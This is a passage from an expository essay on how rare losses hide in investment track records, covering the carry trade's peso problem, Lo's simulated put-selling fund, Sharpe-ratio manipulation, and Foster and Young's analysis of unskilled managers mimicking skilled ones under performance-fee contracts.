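With no crash in its record, the crash-prone fund passes the test after eight months, sooner than the steady fund. Using the fund's true values, it would need about 226 years to pass. For a loss this rare, the skew correction is close to zero before a crash, when it could help. Once a crash enters a 100-month record, the measured ratio itself drops to about 0.04, so the investor hardly needs the correction as a warning.

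López de Prado has kept revising the method. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, September 2025) keeps the minimum length and adds corrections for the number of strategies tried and for the power of the test (its chance of detecting real skill). A 2026 journal article by López de Prado and colleagues describes five common mistakes, including the assumption that returns are normal and independent of one another. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the standard error for markets in which turbulent months tend to follow turbulent months. These changes make the test more accurate about the returns an investor has seen, but they cannot add data on a crash that has not happened yet.

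### Do unseen crashes explain the profits of the carry trade?

Investors still make the peso depositor's bet on a large scale. In the carry trade, they borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in currencies with high ones. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008, substantially revised in 2010) measured the trade's returns across about 20 currencies from 1976 to 2009. Equal bets on each currency earned about 4.8% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.37 for American stocks. The worst monthly loss was 8.9%. Standard measures of risk, such as exposure to the stock market, did not explain the profits.

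An unseen crash could explain the carry trade's profits, but so could many other things that nobody has observed. To look for evidence, Burnside and colleagues compared the carry trade with a hedged version, in which the investor also buys a currency option that caps the loss from a large adverse move. For six currencies from 1987 to 2009, the unhedged version earned 2.96% a year and the hedged version 1.58%.

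The comparison allows an estimate of the unseen loss. Let $g$ be the average gain in ordinary months, adjusted for ordinary risk, and $L$ the loss in the peso event, which has probability $p$. Let $w$ be how much more investors value a dollar during the event than at other times. If markets price the trade fairly, the gains and the weighted losses balance:

$$(1-p)\,g = p\,w\,L.$$

The same equation holds for the hedged version, with its own gain $g_h$ and loss $L_h$. Dividing one by the other removes both unknowns, $p$ and $w$, and leaves

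$$L = L_h\,\frac{g}{g_h}.$$

The option fixes $L_h$ at about 1.05% a month on average. The plain trade's gain is roughly twice the hedged one's, so $L$ is estimated at about 2.2%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. A second set of option prices gave an estimate of about 4%. The wider portfolio had already lost more than either estimate in some months.

A loss this small can explain the profits only if it comes when investors are desperate for money. Burnside and colleagues took a monthly probability of 0.14% from a separate study of economic disasters and found that a dollar would have to be worth about 93 times as much to investors during the event as usual. At that probability, there is a 68% chance that their 268 months of data would contain no such event. Even if the probability were high enough to reduce that chance to 5%, a dollar would still have to be worth 12 times as much as usual.

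They conceded that their method can always find values that fit the carry trade, so they ran the same calculation on American stocks. Hedging the stocks turned a gain of 6.87% a year into a loss of 4.79%, and the implied value of a dollar was 68 times normal, statistically indistinguishable from 93. They concluded that the carry trade does have a peso problem, in which a moderate loss comes at a terrible time. In an earlier version of the same paper, Eichenbaum, Rebelo and colleagues had said that the trade's high Sharpe ratio was not compensation for risk at all.

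The economist Jakub Jurek tested the idea with options that pay only after a large adverse move, and so insure mainly against crashes. Burnside and colleagues had used options that start to pay after almost any adverse move, because the kind Jurek used trade thinly and are relatively expensive. They report that Jurek found in 2008 that the hedged trade still earned a positive and highly significant return. In the version he published in 2014, he concluded that peso problems do not explain the profits.

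Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a peso problem. Neither set of results supports the simplest explanation, that the carry trade looks profitable only because the data don't include its ruinous month. If Burnside and colleagues are right, the average return is real and the danger is in when the losses come, as Ilmanen said of selling crash insurance.

Both tests rely on option prices, though, which is a weakness. If option sellers also judge the danger by a few quiet decades, as Taleb suspects, they will charge too little. Hedging will then look cheaper than it should, and the estimate of $L$ will be too low. The tests also cover mostly rich countries' currencies and do not include the Mexican peso.

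### Waiting as a remedy

A longer record helps when the loss is fairly common and the strategy stays the same. Five years are enough to expose a loss that comes once in 20 months. For the crash-prone fund, an investor who insisted on 299 months of returns would have to wait about 25 years, and the same rule would exclude the steady fund for just as long. Failed funds may also be missing from the data, in which case the remaining long records come disproportionately from lucky funds.

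The other difficulty is that a long record usually mixes periods with different risks. The peg lasted 22 years, or about 264 months. If the chance of a devaluation had been constant, an investor could have ruled out anything above 1.1% a month with 95% confidence. But about 19 of those years came before the inflation gap opened, when there was little reason to devalue. An investor who counted all 22 years would have been most confident in the summer of 1976, when capital was already leaving the country. The inflation figures from the last three years were more useful than the 19 quiet years before them, even though those three years didn't contain a devaluation either.

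Researchers can sometimes use many short histories in place of one long one. The disaster probability that Burnside and colleagues borrowed, 1.7% a year, comes from consumption data for 24 countries over more than 100 years. Those data cover over 2,400 country-years, which at this rate would contain about 40 disasters, more than the 24 or so needed for Lo's precision. But wars and depressions hit many countries at once, so 40 disasters provide less information than 40 independent observations would. Pooling also assumes that the countries have similar disaster risks. An investor assessing a single currency or fund has to decide which others resemble it before there is any crash to compare.

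## Capital Decimation Partners, a simulated fund that sold crash insurance

An investor who knows a fund's holdings can sometimes calculate how much it would lose in a crash without waiting for one. Lo invented a hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, for which this is easy. It only sold put options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike, on a stated date. The seller receives an upfront payment, the premium, and owes the buyer the difference if the market price ends up below the strike.

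Selling puts with strikes well below the market amounts to selling insurance against a crash. Lo's fund began with $10 million in December 1991. Each month it sold as many puts as its capital allowed under the exchange's collateral rules, with strikes about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry. Lo calculated the results from actual market prices for January 1992 to December 1999.

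| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio, annual | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |

In the last row, Lo lists total returns of 2,721% and 367%, but his yearly figures multiply out to 27.2 and 3.67 times the starting sum, so the gains were about 2,620% and 267%. A reader of Econbrowser, an economics blog, also pointed out an error in his trades for 1992. The fund received $1.06 million for its first batch of puts, which is the most it could earn on them, but Lo's table shows a profit of $1.87 million. Correcting this and a smaller omission lowers the 1992 return from 46.9% to about 39%, though the fund still beats the index easily.

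The fund's two worst months were August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. It lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, almost a third of its value in total. It gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. Lo thinks a real fund would probably have closed in September, when Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble, and missed the rebound.

### Why the standard deviation gave no warning

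The fund lost money in only two of its 79 months up to July 1998, and the larger loss was 2.8%. Based on Lo's monthly figures, its average return over that period was 3.2% a month, against 1.5% for the index, and its standard deviation was 3.0 percentage points, against 2.8. With a risk-free rate of 5% a year, the annual Sharpe ratios are about 3.2 for the fund and 1.3 for the index. To an investor, the fund would have looked about as steady as the stock market, with about twice the average return.

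As long as the index stays well above the strikes, a put seller's results depend little on market moves, because the options lose value as they approach expiry and the fund keeps the premium. The index did not fall far enough in any of those 79 months to hurt the fund badly. Lo warns that institutions which divide their money according to each fund's standard deviation can give such a fund an unusually large share.

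The full record, including 1998, is not much more informative. The skew of the 96 monthly returns is slightly positive, about 0.25, because the two rebound months outweigh the two bad ones. An investor who screened funds for negative skew would not have rejected this one. The usual measure of market exposure fails too. The fund's correlation with the index (0.60) and the two standard deviations imply that it moved by about 1% on average for each 1% move in the index. By that measure, the fund should lose about 20% when the market falls 20%.

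### Repricing the first position

The fund's first trade, on December 20, 1991, shows what such a fall would have cost. The index stood at 387.04, and the fund sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 for 4.625 each. Each contract covers 100 times the index, so the fund would have owed $230,000 for every point the index ended below 360.

On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, as Carlson (2006) records, or 20.5% to one decimal place. The same fall from 387.04 would have taken the index to about 307.8. The following is arithmetic on Lo's position, not a result he reports:

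$$230{,}000 \times (360 - 307.8) - 230{,}000 \times 4.625 \approx \$12.0\text{ million} - \$1.1\text{ million} = \$10.9\text{ million}.$$

The fund had $10 million. It would have lost everything and owed almost another million.

| Fall in the index | Owed to the buyers | Result after the premium | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7% | 0 | +$1.1 million | +11% |
| 8.9% (worst month of 1992–1999) | $1.7 million | −$0.6 million | −6% |
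| 15% | $7.1 million | −$6.1 million | −61% |
| 20.5% (October 19, 1987) | $12.0 million | −$10.9 million | −109% |

These figures count only intrinsic value, which is what the puts would pay if they expired at that index level. Buying back a put with weeks left costs more than that, especially in a panic. In August 1998 the index fell 8.9% and the fund, with a different set of puts, lost 18.3%, three times the loss in the second row. Under the formula Lo used, the exchange would also have raised the collateral requirement on this position from $6.1 million to $10.6 million just as the fund ran out of money.

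To run this test, an investor needs the strike, the number of contracts and the fund's capital, none of which can be worked out from monthly returns. The investor also has to choose a crash from outside the record, because the index didn't fall by more than 8.9% in any of the 96 months. That choice takes judgment, because the first position would have barely survived a 19% fall and the calculation doesn't give the probability of a 20% fall. But it does show that the fund could not survive a fall as large as one that had happened only four years earlier.

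### A second fund that hides the same risk in share trades

If the first fund published its positions, investors would see immediately that it only sold puts. Lo therefore describes a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which takes on the same kind of risk without selling options. It trades the shares of 500 companies with borrowed money, and he shows its weekly holdings in one of them, XYZ.

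At the start, XYZ trades at $40 and the fund holds 7,057 shares. Three weeks later the price has fallen to $36.50 and the fund holds 33,013. By the seventh week the price is back to $39.875 and the fund has cut its holding to 5,843. This looks like an ordinary contrarian strategy, in which a manager buys shares after they fall and sells them after they recover.

The fund's trades replicate the sale of a two-year put with a strike of $25. Someone who has sold a put loses little when the share price first slips, but loses more on each further dollar of decline as the price nears the strike. A trader can copy that pattern of losses by holding a few shares while the price is high and buying more as it falls. When the price dips and recovers, the trader buys low and sells high, and these small profits take the place of the option premium. But if the price keeps falling, the trader ends up holding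 the most shares while they are still losing value.

Repricing this fund's current holdings would therefore understate its risk. A 20% fall in XYZ costs little if the fund still has its original 7,057 shares, but in Lo's table the holding more than quadruples after a fall of under 9%. To run a proper stress test, the investor has to know the trading rule as well as the positions. Lo adds that 500 separate puts on individual shares bring in more premium than puts on the index, so the second fund would probably have a better record than the first.

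### Raising the Sharpe ratio without skill

A manager with no ability to pick investments could get a high Sharpe ratio by copying Lo's first fund. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) calculated how much such a manager can raise the ratio. In one of their examples, a stock index has an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, and the risk-free rate is 5%, which gives the index a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. The highest ratio the manager can reach by holding the index and trading options on it is 0.748.

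Selling only two kinds of option achieves most of the gain. For each unit of the index, the manager sells 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the starting price and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it. (A call is the right to buy at a fixed price, so its seller gives up gains beyond that price.) This brings the ratio to 0.743. Selling the calls helps because very large gains lower the ratio more by raising the standard deviation than they increase it by raising the average return. Selling the puts brings in steady income in exchange for a rare large loss.

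The Sharpe ratio penalizes large gains so heavily that even perfect foresight produces only a moderate score. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year, buys those and bets against the rest. Applied to American shares from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never had a losing year and typically earned about 64%, but in about half the industries its Sharpe ratio was not much above 3. Lo's fund, which used no foresight, had a ratio of about 3.2 up to July 1998.

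The true Sharpe ratio, which counts crashes at their proper frequency, rises from 0.631 to 0.748, so a longer record would not remove the increase. The advantage can be far greater in a short record. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, repeats an extreme example in which a manager sells one option that pays only after a large market move and puts everything else in risk-free assets. If the option expires worthless, the fund earns more than the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of zero, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite.

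A manager can also raise the ratio by taking more risk after a bad start to the measurement period and less after an unusually good one. Ingersoll, Spiegel, Goetzmann and Welch (2007) found in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* that such tactics substantially affect popular measures even when trading is expensive.

### A measure designed to resist manipulation

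The 2007 article proposes a replacement for the Sharpe ratio. Rácz gives the formula as

$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right).$$

$T$ is the number of periods, $\Delta t$ the length of each in years, $r_t$ the fund's return and $r_{f,t}$ the risk-free rate. $\rho$ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and is usually between 2 and 4. The result can be read as a yearly return, so a fund that scores 5% is worth as much to this investor as a riskless asset paying 5 percentage points more than the risk-free rate.

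The exponent makes large losses weigh far more than gains. With $\rho = 3$ and the risk-free rate ignored, a month that gains 10% adds 0.83 to the sum, a month that loses half adds 4, and a month that loses everything makes the sum infinite. A higher sum means a lower score, so no number of good months can make up for a total loss.

Rácz lists the properties that protect the measure. It rises with returns, but by less and less as they grow, so added leverage cannot raise it without limit. Each period also enters the sum separately, so a manager gains nothing by changing the fund's risk in response to earlier results. Together with the power form of the formula, these properties prevent a manager without special information from raising the expected score by departing from the market benchmark. But like Risky's unbiased sample mean, a score that is right on average can still be too high in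 most short records.

Lo's monthly returns provide a test of the measure on a record without a crash. With $\rho = 3$ and a risk-free rate of 5% a year, Capital Decimation Partners scores about 32% for the 79 months to July 1998, and the index scores about 11%. Over all eight years, the scores are about 32% and 10%. The measure would not have flagged the fund and would have ranked it far above the market. One more month with a loss of about 55% would have lowered the fund's score to the index's, and the loss in the stress test would have given it the lowest possible score.

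The measure scores the invented crash-prone fund at about 8% a year on a record without crashes, compared with 4.6% for the steady fund. If the crashes are included at their true frequency, the crash-prone fund's score falls to about −10%. So the measure handles rare losses well when the investor knows about them and would otherwise undervalue them, but it can't detect losses that are missing from the data.

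Its penalty for negative skew is also small unless returns are very volatile. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, calculated this penalty for a range of return distributions. At a monthly volatility of 6%, close to that of Lo's fund, and with $\rho = 3$, one extra unit of negative skew raises the total penalty for risk by about 3%. That is only 0.2 percentage points a year, and the fund was more than 20 points ahead of the index.

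A related figure, the doubt ratio, is meant to catch suspicious records. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one, and a very high value means that a fund has earned too much for how little its returns vary. In the study Rácz describes, 34 of 1,710 hedge funds had ratios above 150, and other statistical tests raised suspicions about 80% of them. The fund with a single worthless option would have an infinite doubt ratio, so the check would catch it. Lo's fund has a ratio of only about 20 over the eight years and about 65 up to July 1998, because its returns varied enough to look natural.

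### When selling insurance is sound

Selling puts is not in itself a fraud or a mistake. Lo points out that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, take on the risk of rare catastrophic losses as a business. They know how much each kind of catastrophe would cost and how likely it is, and they set aside capital to match.

Whether the first position was sound depends on its price and on the capital behind it. The price looks reasonable. If only falls like that of October 1987 cost the seller money, they would have to happen about once every 11 three-month periods, or every three years, to use up the premiums. Smaller falls and the cost of buying back puts early would reduce that margin, but a seller who could survive every crash might well have made money, as Ilmanen's reading of the evidence suggests.

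The fund clearly had too little capital. To limit the loss in the stress test to a quarter of its capital, it would have needed about $44 million behind the same 2,300 puts instead of $10 million. The $1.06 million premium would then have been a return of 2.4% over three months rather than 10.6%. As a reader suggested on Econbrowser, a fund can also limit the loss by spending part of the premium on puts with a lower strike, so that another seller covers the worst of a crash.

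The fund with $44 million and the one with $10 million have the same Sharpe ratio if the extra money earns the risk-free rate, because the average excess return and the standard deviation shrink in the same proportion. An investor who compared average returns would prefer the fund with $10 million, and so might a manager who takes a share of the profits.

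## The unskilled manager who copies a skilled one's returns

Hedge fund managers usually take a share of the profits. Under the common "two and twenty" contract, a manager collects 2% of the fund's value each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark, such as the interest on government bonds. The manager pays nothing back after a loss. Economists call this kind of pay convex because it rises faster with good results than it falls with bad ones.

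Suppose a $100 million fund is equally likely to beat its benchmark by 20% or fall short by 20%. The manager's bonus is $4 million in a good year and zero in a bad one, so the manager earns an average bonus of $2 million a year from a strategy that adds nothing for the investors. If the losses are rare and ruinous, the manager earns a bonus nearly every year, and until a loss occurs, the unbroken record attracts new money that brings in more fees.

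Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, calculated how much a manager with no skill can earn this way. They showed that he can copy any skilled manager's returns for years without knowing how she produces them, and that, relative to the average returns each delivers, his expected fees are at least as high as hers.

### How to copy a record

The idea comes from game theory. The mathematician David Gale proved that the first player in the board game Chomp must have a winning strategy, although he could not say what it was. He argued that if the second player had one, the first player could steal it. Foster and Young's unskilled manager, whom they call a mimic, steals a performance record instead of a strategy.

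The mimic sells binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The event might be a fall in a stock index below some level by the end of the day. To beat government bonds by 10% this year with a $100 million fund, he does the following:

1. He picks an event to which the market gives odds of 1 in 11, so that an option paying $1 sells for about 9.1 cents.
2. He sells 110 million of these options for $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer if the event happens.
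3. If the event doesn't happen, he keeps the $110 million and holds bonds for the rest of the year.
4. If it does happen, the buyers take everything and the fund is finished.

In general, to multiply a fund of size $w$ by a factor $x$, he sells $q$ options at a price of $v = 1 - 1/x$ each. He can cover them all if $w + vq = q$, which gives $q = xw$. If the price of the option equals the true probability of the event, the fund survives with probability $1/x$. To copy a series of yearly factors $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, he repeats the trade every year, and

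$$P(\text{the whole record appears}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}.$$

The probability can be higher than this because shares in the model rise faster on average than bonds, which makes a fall in shares somewhat less likely than the option's price implies. Foster and Young had assumed in their March 2008 draft that the options sell for their expected value.

The second half of the theorem concerns fees. Let $y$ be the benchmark's growth factor, and let $\phi$ be the fee per dollar when a fund beats the benchmark by the factor $x$. The skilled manager always earns $\phi$ and always delivers $xy$. The mimic earns $\phi$ with probability $1/x$, and delivers $y$ on average. Their expected fees, as a share of the returns they deliver on average, are therefore the same:

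$$\frac{\phi}{xy} = \frac{\phi/x}{y}.$$

This holds for any contract that never charges the manager for losses, whatever the bonus rate or the benchmark.

### Ten years with $100 million

In Foster and Young's main example, the skilled manager beats a 5% bond yield by 10% every year, so her fund grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155 before fees. Her yearly fee is 2% of 1.155 plus 20% of 0.105 (the gain above 5%), or about 4.4 cents per dollar in the fund at the start of the year. A mimic who aims for the same record has a 38.6% chance ($1/1.1^{10}$) of lasting ten years.

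The table compares both with an honest manager who has no skill and simply holds the bonds. It assumes that nobody adds or withdraws money.

| | Skilled manager | Mimic | Honest bond holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fund lasts ten years | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| Expected fees over ten years | $74 million | $42 million | $24 million |
| Investors' average final wealth | $286 million | $110 million | $133 million |

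Foster and Young likewise put the mimic's expected fees at somewhat over $40 million. Their figure for the skilled manager is over $80 million, which is too high because they apply the 4.4% to the fund's year-end value instead of its opening value.

Investors who bought the bonds themselves would have $163 million. Investors who use the mimic have a 61% chance of losing everything and a 39% chance of ending up with $286 million. Those who make money will probably recommend him to their friends.

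The honest bond holder's $24 million is unrealistic, because few investors would stay for ten years in a fund that earns them 2.9% when bonds pay 5%. The mimic's extra return keeps his investors, and because his record is identical to the skilled manager's until the crash, he attracts new money at the same rate as she does. If every successful year brings in new money equal to 10% of the fund, his expected fees rise from $42 million to $67 million, and the eventual crash destroys a larger sum.

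His lack of skill may also go undetected. The March 2008 draft describes a man named Oz who sells options with a 10% chance of paying out and plans to close his fund after five years. Oz has a 59% chance of avoiding a crash and returning the money to satisfied investors. Foster and Young add that it makes little difference to investors whether such a manager is a con artist or honestly believes he can outsmart the market.

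### How many years it takes to tell them apart

Until the crash, the mimic's returns are the same as the skilled manager's, so no statistic calculated from them can tell the two apart. The investor can only consider how likely a mimic is to have lasted this long. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider a manager who beats the market by 8% every year and an investor who initially thinks the manager is equally likely to be skilled or a mimic. A skilled manager produces this record for certain, and a mimic produces $t$ years of it with probability $1/1.08^t$. The investor is 95% sure of skill when $1.08^t$ reaches 19, which takes about 38 years.

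When the copied return is 10% a year, an investor who starts out 50% sure that a manager is skilled needs to see 31 years of such returns to be 95% sure. After ten years the investor can be only 72% sure, or 22% sure if they started out believing that one manager in ten is skilled.

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) turns this reasoning into a statistical test for alpha, the investment industry's word for return that comes from skill. The usual test compares the average excess return with its scatter, so it can show strong evidence of skill in a mimic whose returns barely vary. The Markov test compounds the excess returns instead. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has a probability of at most $1/c$ of reaching $c$. A manager without skill therefore has at most a one-in-twenty chance of multiplying money twentyfold relative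 to the market, however he trades. The ten-year record above multiplies money by only 2.59 relative to the market, which a manager without skill could achieve 39% of the time.

Foster and colleagues tested the well-known investment record of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. After adjusting it for market movements and applying various amounts of leverage, they found that an unskilled manager would have at most a 0.00095 probability of doing as well. But they had chosen Berkshire because it had done well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the standard correction multiplies this bound by 500, giving 0.475. The correction is cautious, but it shows how little even a long record can prove once the investor allows for hidden losses and for having picked the winner.

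### Changing the contract

Investors who cannot identify the mimic from his returns might still write a contract that he would refuse and a skilled manager would accept. Foster and Young tested four common proposals.

A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, so the manager cannot collect a second bonus for recovering an earlier loss. The mimic keeps his fund in Treasury bonds between trades. The fund reaches a new peak every year until a loss wipes it out, so the high-water mark never reduces his bonuses.

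The second proposal is to defer the bonus until the fund closes. Suppose the mimic still collects the 2% management fee each year but receives the 20% bonus only after ten years. If the fund survives, the bonus is

$$0.20 \times (1.1^{10} - 1) \times 0.98^{9} \times 1.05^{10} \times \$100\text{ million} = \$43.3\text{ million}.$$

The first bracket is the compounded excess return of 159%, and the powers of 0.98 and 1.05 account for the management fees and the bond interest. Foster and Young call $43.3 million the expected bonus, but they left out the risk of a crash. Multiplying that figure by the 38.6% chance of survival gives an expected bonus of $16.7 million.

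Their conclusion still holds. The mimic also expects $24 million in management fees, so his expected total is about $41 million, compared with $42 million when he collects the bonus every year. But deferring the bonus means he can't use the money in the meantime. Discounted at 5% a year, the expected bonus is worth about $10 million at the start, a third less than the yearly bonuses would be, though a patient manager would still take the contract.

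Noe and Young make the same point about a bank trader they call Mr. McCoy, who runs $500 million and earns 20% of the amount by which he beats the market. Each year he sells options that have a 5% chance of paying out. In a good year he beats the market by about 5% and collects $5 million, or 1% of the fund. If the bank instead calculates his bonus over five years, he has a 77% chance of receiving a single payment of 5.5% of the original fund. His expected bonus over the five years is about 4.3% of the fund under either arrangement.

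Banks have also proposed paying bonuses in contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares if the bank's capital falls too low. Noe and Young object that buyers of these bonds demand more interest when the bank is riskier. If the annual chance of conversion is 5% and conversion wipes out the bond, a fair interest rate is about 5.3 percentage points above the safe rate. The extra interest offsets the extra risk, so the bonus is worth the same on average. The trader therefore still earns a larger bonus by taking more risk.

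### Deferral in banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments began to require banks to defer bonuses. Britain loosened its rules in October 2025, when the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers from up to eight years to four, close to the four to five years that European Union law requires.

For a trader like McCoy, shortening the wait from eight years to four lowers the chance that the loss arrives before he is paid, from 34% to 19%. The model implies that neither wait would deter him if he is patient and cares only about his average pay. But with a longer wait, the bank withholds more bonuses that turn out to be undeserved.

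Delaying a bonus also makes it more expensive. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* models the timing of a bank employee's bonus. By waiting longer, the bank learns more about how carefully the employee worked, because bad loans take time to default. But an impatient employee values a delayed bonus less, so the bank has to offer more.

### Making the manager share the loss

The third proposal is that the manager keep some of his own money in the fund. Say the mimic owns $10 million of the $100 million. His stake has a 38.6% chance of growing to 2.59 times what it would have been worth in bonds, and a 61.4% chance of vanishing. On average, the stake is worth as much as it would have been in bonds, and he still expects about $38 million in fees on the other $90 million. Foster and Young note that he could also use derivatives to cancel out his own exposure.

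Their fourth remedy is a penalty for poor results, which the manager must deposit in advance so that he cannot avoid paying. They consider this the most satisfactory approach in theory, but it fails for a less obvious reason. Let $D$ be the deposit, $F$ the fee after a successful run, and $G$ the compounded growth factor of the excess returns, with ordinary interest left out. The mimic succeeds with probability $1/G$ and loses the deposit otherwise, so he accepts the contract if

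$$\frac{F}{G} > D\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right), \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad F > D\,(G-1).$$

The skilled manager never loses the deposit, but she gives up the $D(G-1)$ she could have earned by investing it herself. She accepts the contract if $F > D(G-1)$, the same condition under which the mimic accepts. If the fee for a successful ten years is $60 million, a deposit of $37.6 million or more deters the mimic. But a skilled manager could earn $60 million by investing $37.6 million herself, so she has no reason to accept the contract either.

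This assumes she can earn the same 10% on her own money. If her method needs a large fund, a research staff or a bank's trading desk, tying up the deposit costs her less than it costs the mimic in expected losses. A large enough deposit could then keep him out without excluding her, provided she has the money or can borrow it.

The 2008 draft had examined the four remedies separately. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the published version, adds clawbacks, which let investors recover bonuses they have already paid, and concludes more generally that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. According to the article, deferral and clawbacks will not stop the gaming unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

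The 2010 article contrasts pay schemes with performance measures, some of which managers cannot manipulate. One difference is that a score can fall without limit, while a manager's pay can fall only by as much as investors can take from him. The manipulation-proof measure that Goetzmann and colleagues helped to design gives the lowest possible score to a fund that loses everything, however good its earlier years.

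### If the options are mispriced

The price of crash insurance affects the mimic's income, but his survival depends on the true probability of a crash. If the insurance is expensive, as Ilmanen believes, an event priced at 9.1% might really happen only 6% of the time. The fund would then have a 54% chance of lasting ten years, and the mimic's expected fees would be $51 million. His fund would beat bonds before fees, but his fees would exceed the gain, leaving investors with $154 million on average, compared with $163 million from bonds.

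If Taleb is right and crash insurance is too cheap, the true probability of a crash might be 12% a year. The mimic's chance of lasting ten years then falls to 28%, but the mimic can still expect $35 million, so the mispricing matters less to the manager than to the investors.

The calculation also leaves out trading costs and assumes that the mimic can sell $110 million of binary options without moving the price. Foster and Young explain that a trader can approximate a binary option with two ordinary ones. The mimic also holds enough money to pay the buyers in full. These conditions therefore seem easier to meet in a large index market than in a thin one.

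### Would a cautious manager do this?

Foster and Young mostly assume that the mimic is risk-neutral, so he cares only about his average earnings. They argue that a cautious manager could spread his risk by starting several funds under apparently separate management. If he ran ten funds with independent bets, the chance of all ten failing within ten years would be under 1%. But he would have to hide the connection between the funds, and bets that the stock market won't fall are not independent.

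Under the ordinary contract, even a cautious manager with one fund might accept the risk, because he has none of his own money at stake. He has a 9% chance of earning nothing because the fund crashes in its first year, and about a 50% chance of collecting at least seven years of fees. A deferred bonus or a large personal stake would deter him more than it would a risk-neutral mimic, so these remedies probably work better in practice than in the model. A manager who could have a good career elsewhere also has more to lose from a public failure.

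Convex pay can lead a manager to take less risk as well as more. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse manager whose pay works like an option on the fund. The manager takes extreme risks when the fund is far below the level at which the option pays. Otherwise, the manager may take less risk than with personal money, and granting more options leads the manager to reduce risk further. The option magnifies the effect of the fund's movements on the manager's pay, so a cautious manager makes the fund itself steadier.

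Future fees can have a similar effect. In *The economics of hedge funds*, even a risk-neutral manager borrows less after losses, because the manager keeps collecting fees only if the fund survives. But that manager's strategy really earns excess returns, so the fund is worth protecting. A mimic who avoids risk earns only the bond yield, and his investors may leave anyway.

The data do not show the caution that this model predicts. *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts* finds that as hedge funds fall further below their high-water marks, their expected returns fall, their returns become more variable, and more of the funds close. This pattern fits Carpenter's manager who is far below the bonus threshold, but it is weaker evidence about the mimic, who takes the same risk when his fund is at its peak.

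The direction of the risk matters as well as its size. Carpenter's reply concerns a fund's overall volatility, but a mimic's volatility looks low until the crash. *Risk choices and compensation design* finds that for many kinds of projects, pay resembling options deters rare large losses better than pay resembling shares. Shareholders can cap the gains that count toward a manager's pay, which gives the manager less reason to accept a hidden risk in exchange for a higher ordinary return. But a cap would not keep out Foster and Young's mimic, who could aim for the return at which pay is capped.

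### What hedge fund investors have paid

Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, added up 22 years of hedge fund bonuses. The contracts set an average rate of about 20% of profits, but investors as a group paid about 50% of their combined profit. Suppose one fund gains $100 million and pays a bonus of $20 million, while another loses $60 million and pays none. The investors' combined profit before fees is $40 million, and the bonus is half of that.

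High-water marks should correct some of this over time, because the losing fund has to recover its $60 million before it can charge another bonus. But funds often close before then, and their investors lose the credit against future bonuses. Ben-David and colleagues also blame investors who chase past returns, since those who add money after the good years take the later losses on it without having made the earlier gains.

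These figures measure the cost of convex pay, but they do not show how many managers hide the risk of a crash. Ordinary luck would also push the effective rate above 20%, because managers charge fees on gains but don't refund them after losses. More direct evidence comes from a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, which Foster and Young cite. It found that the returns of many hedge funds that trade shares resemble those of someone who sells puts on the stock market, as Lo's simulated fund did. Foster and Young caution that this does not prove the managers are doing so on purpose.

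If mimics are common, they could also drive out better managers. Starting a fund costs little, and the expected fees are large. Foster and Young compare the industry to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot recognize a bad car offer less for every car, so owners of good ones stop selling. Investors who have seen enough funds collapse might withdraw from skilled and unskilled managers alike.

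### Contracts that respond to performance, and disclosure

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about contracts, but they study a different problem. In their model, a manager who may have skill chooses between using it and gambling to look better. When contracts are short, gambling is most tempting if skilled managers can earn a lot for each unit of risk, because investors then draw strong conclusions from a good record. It is also more tempting if a skilled manager can apply that skill to much larger sums.

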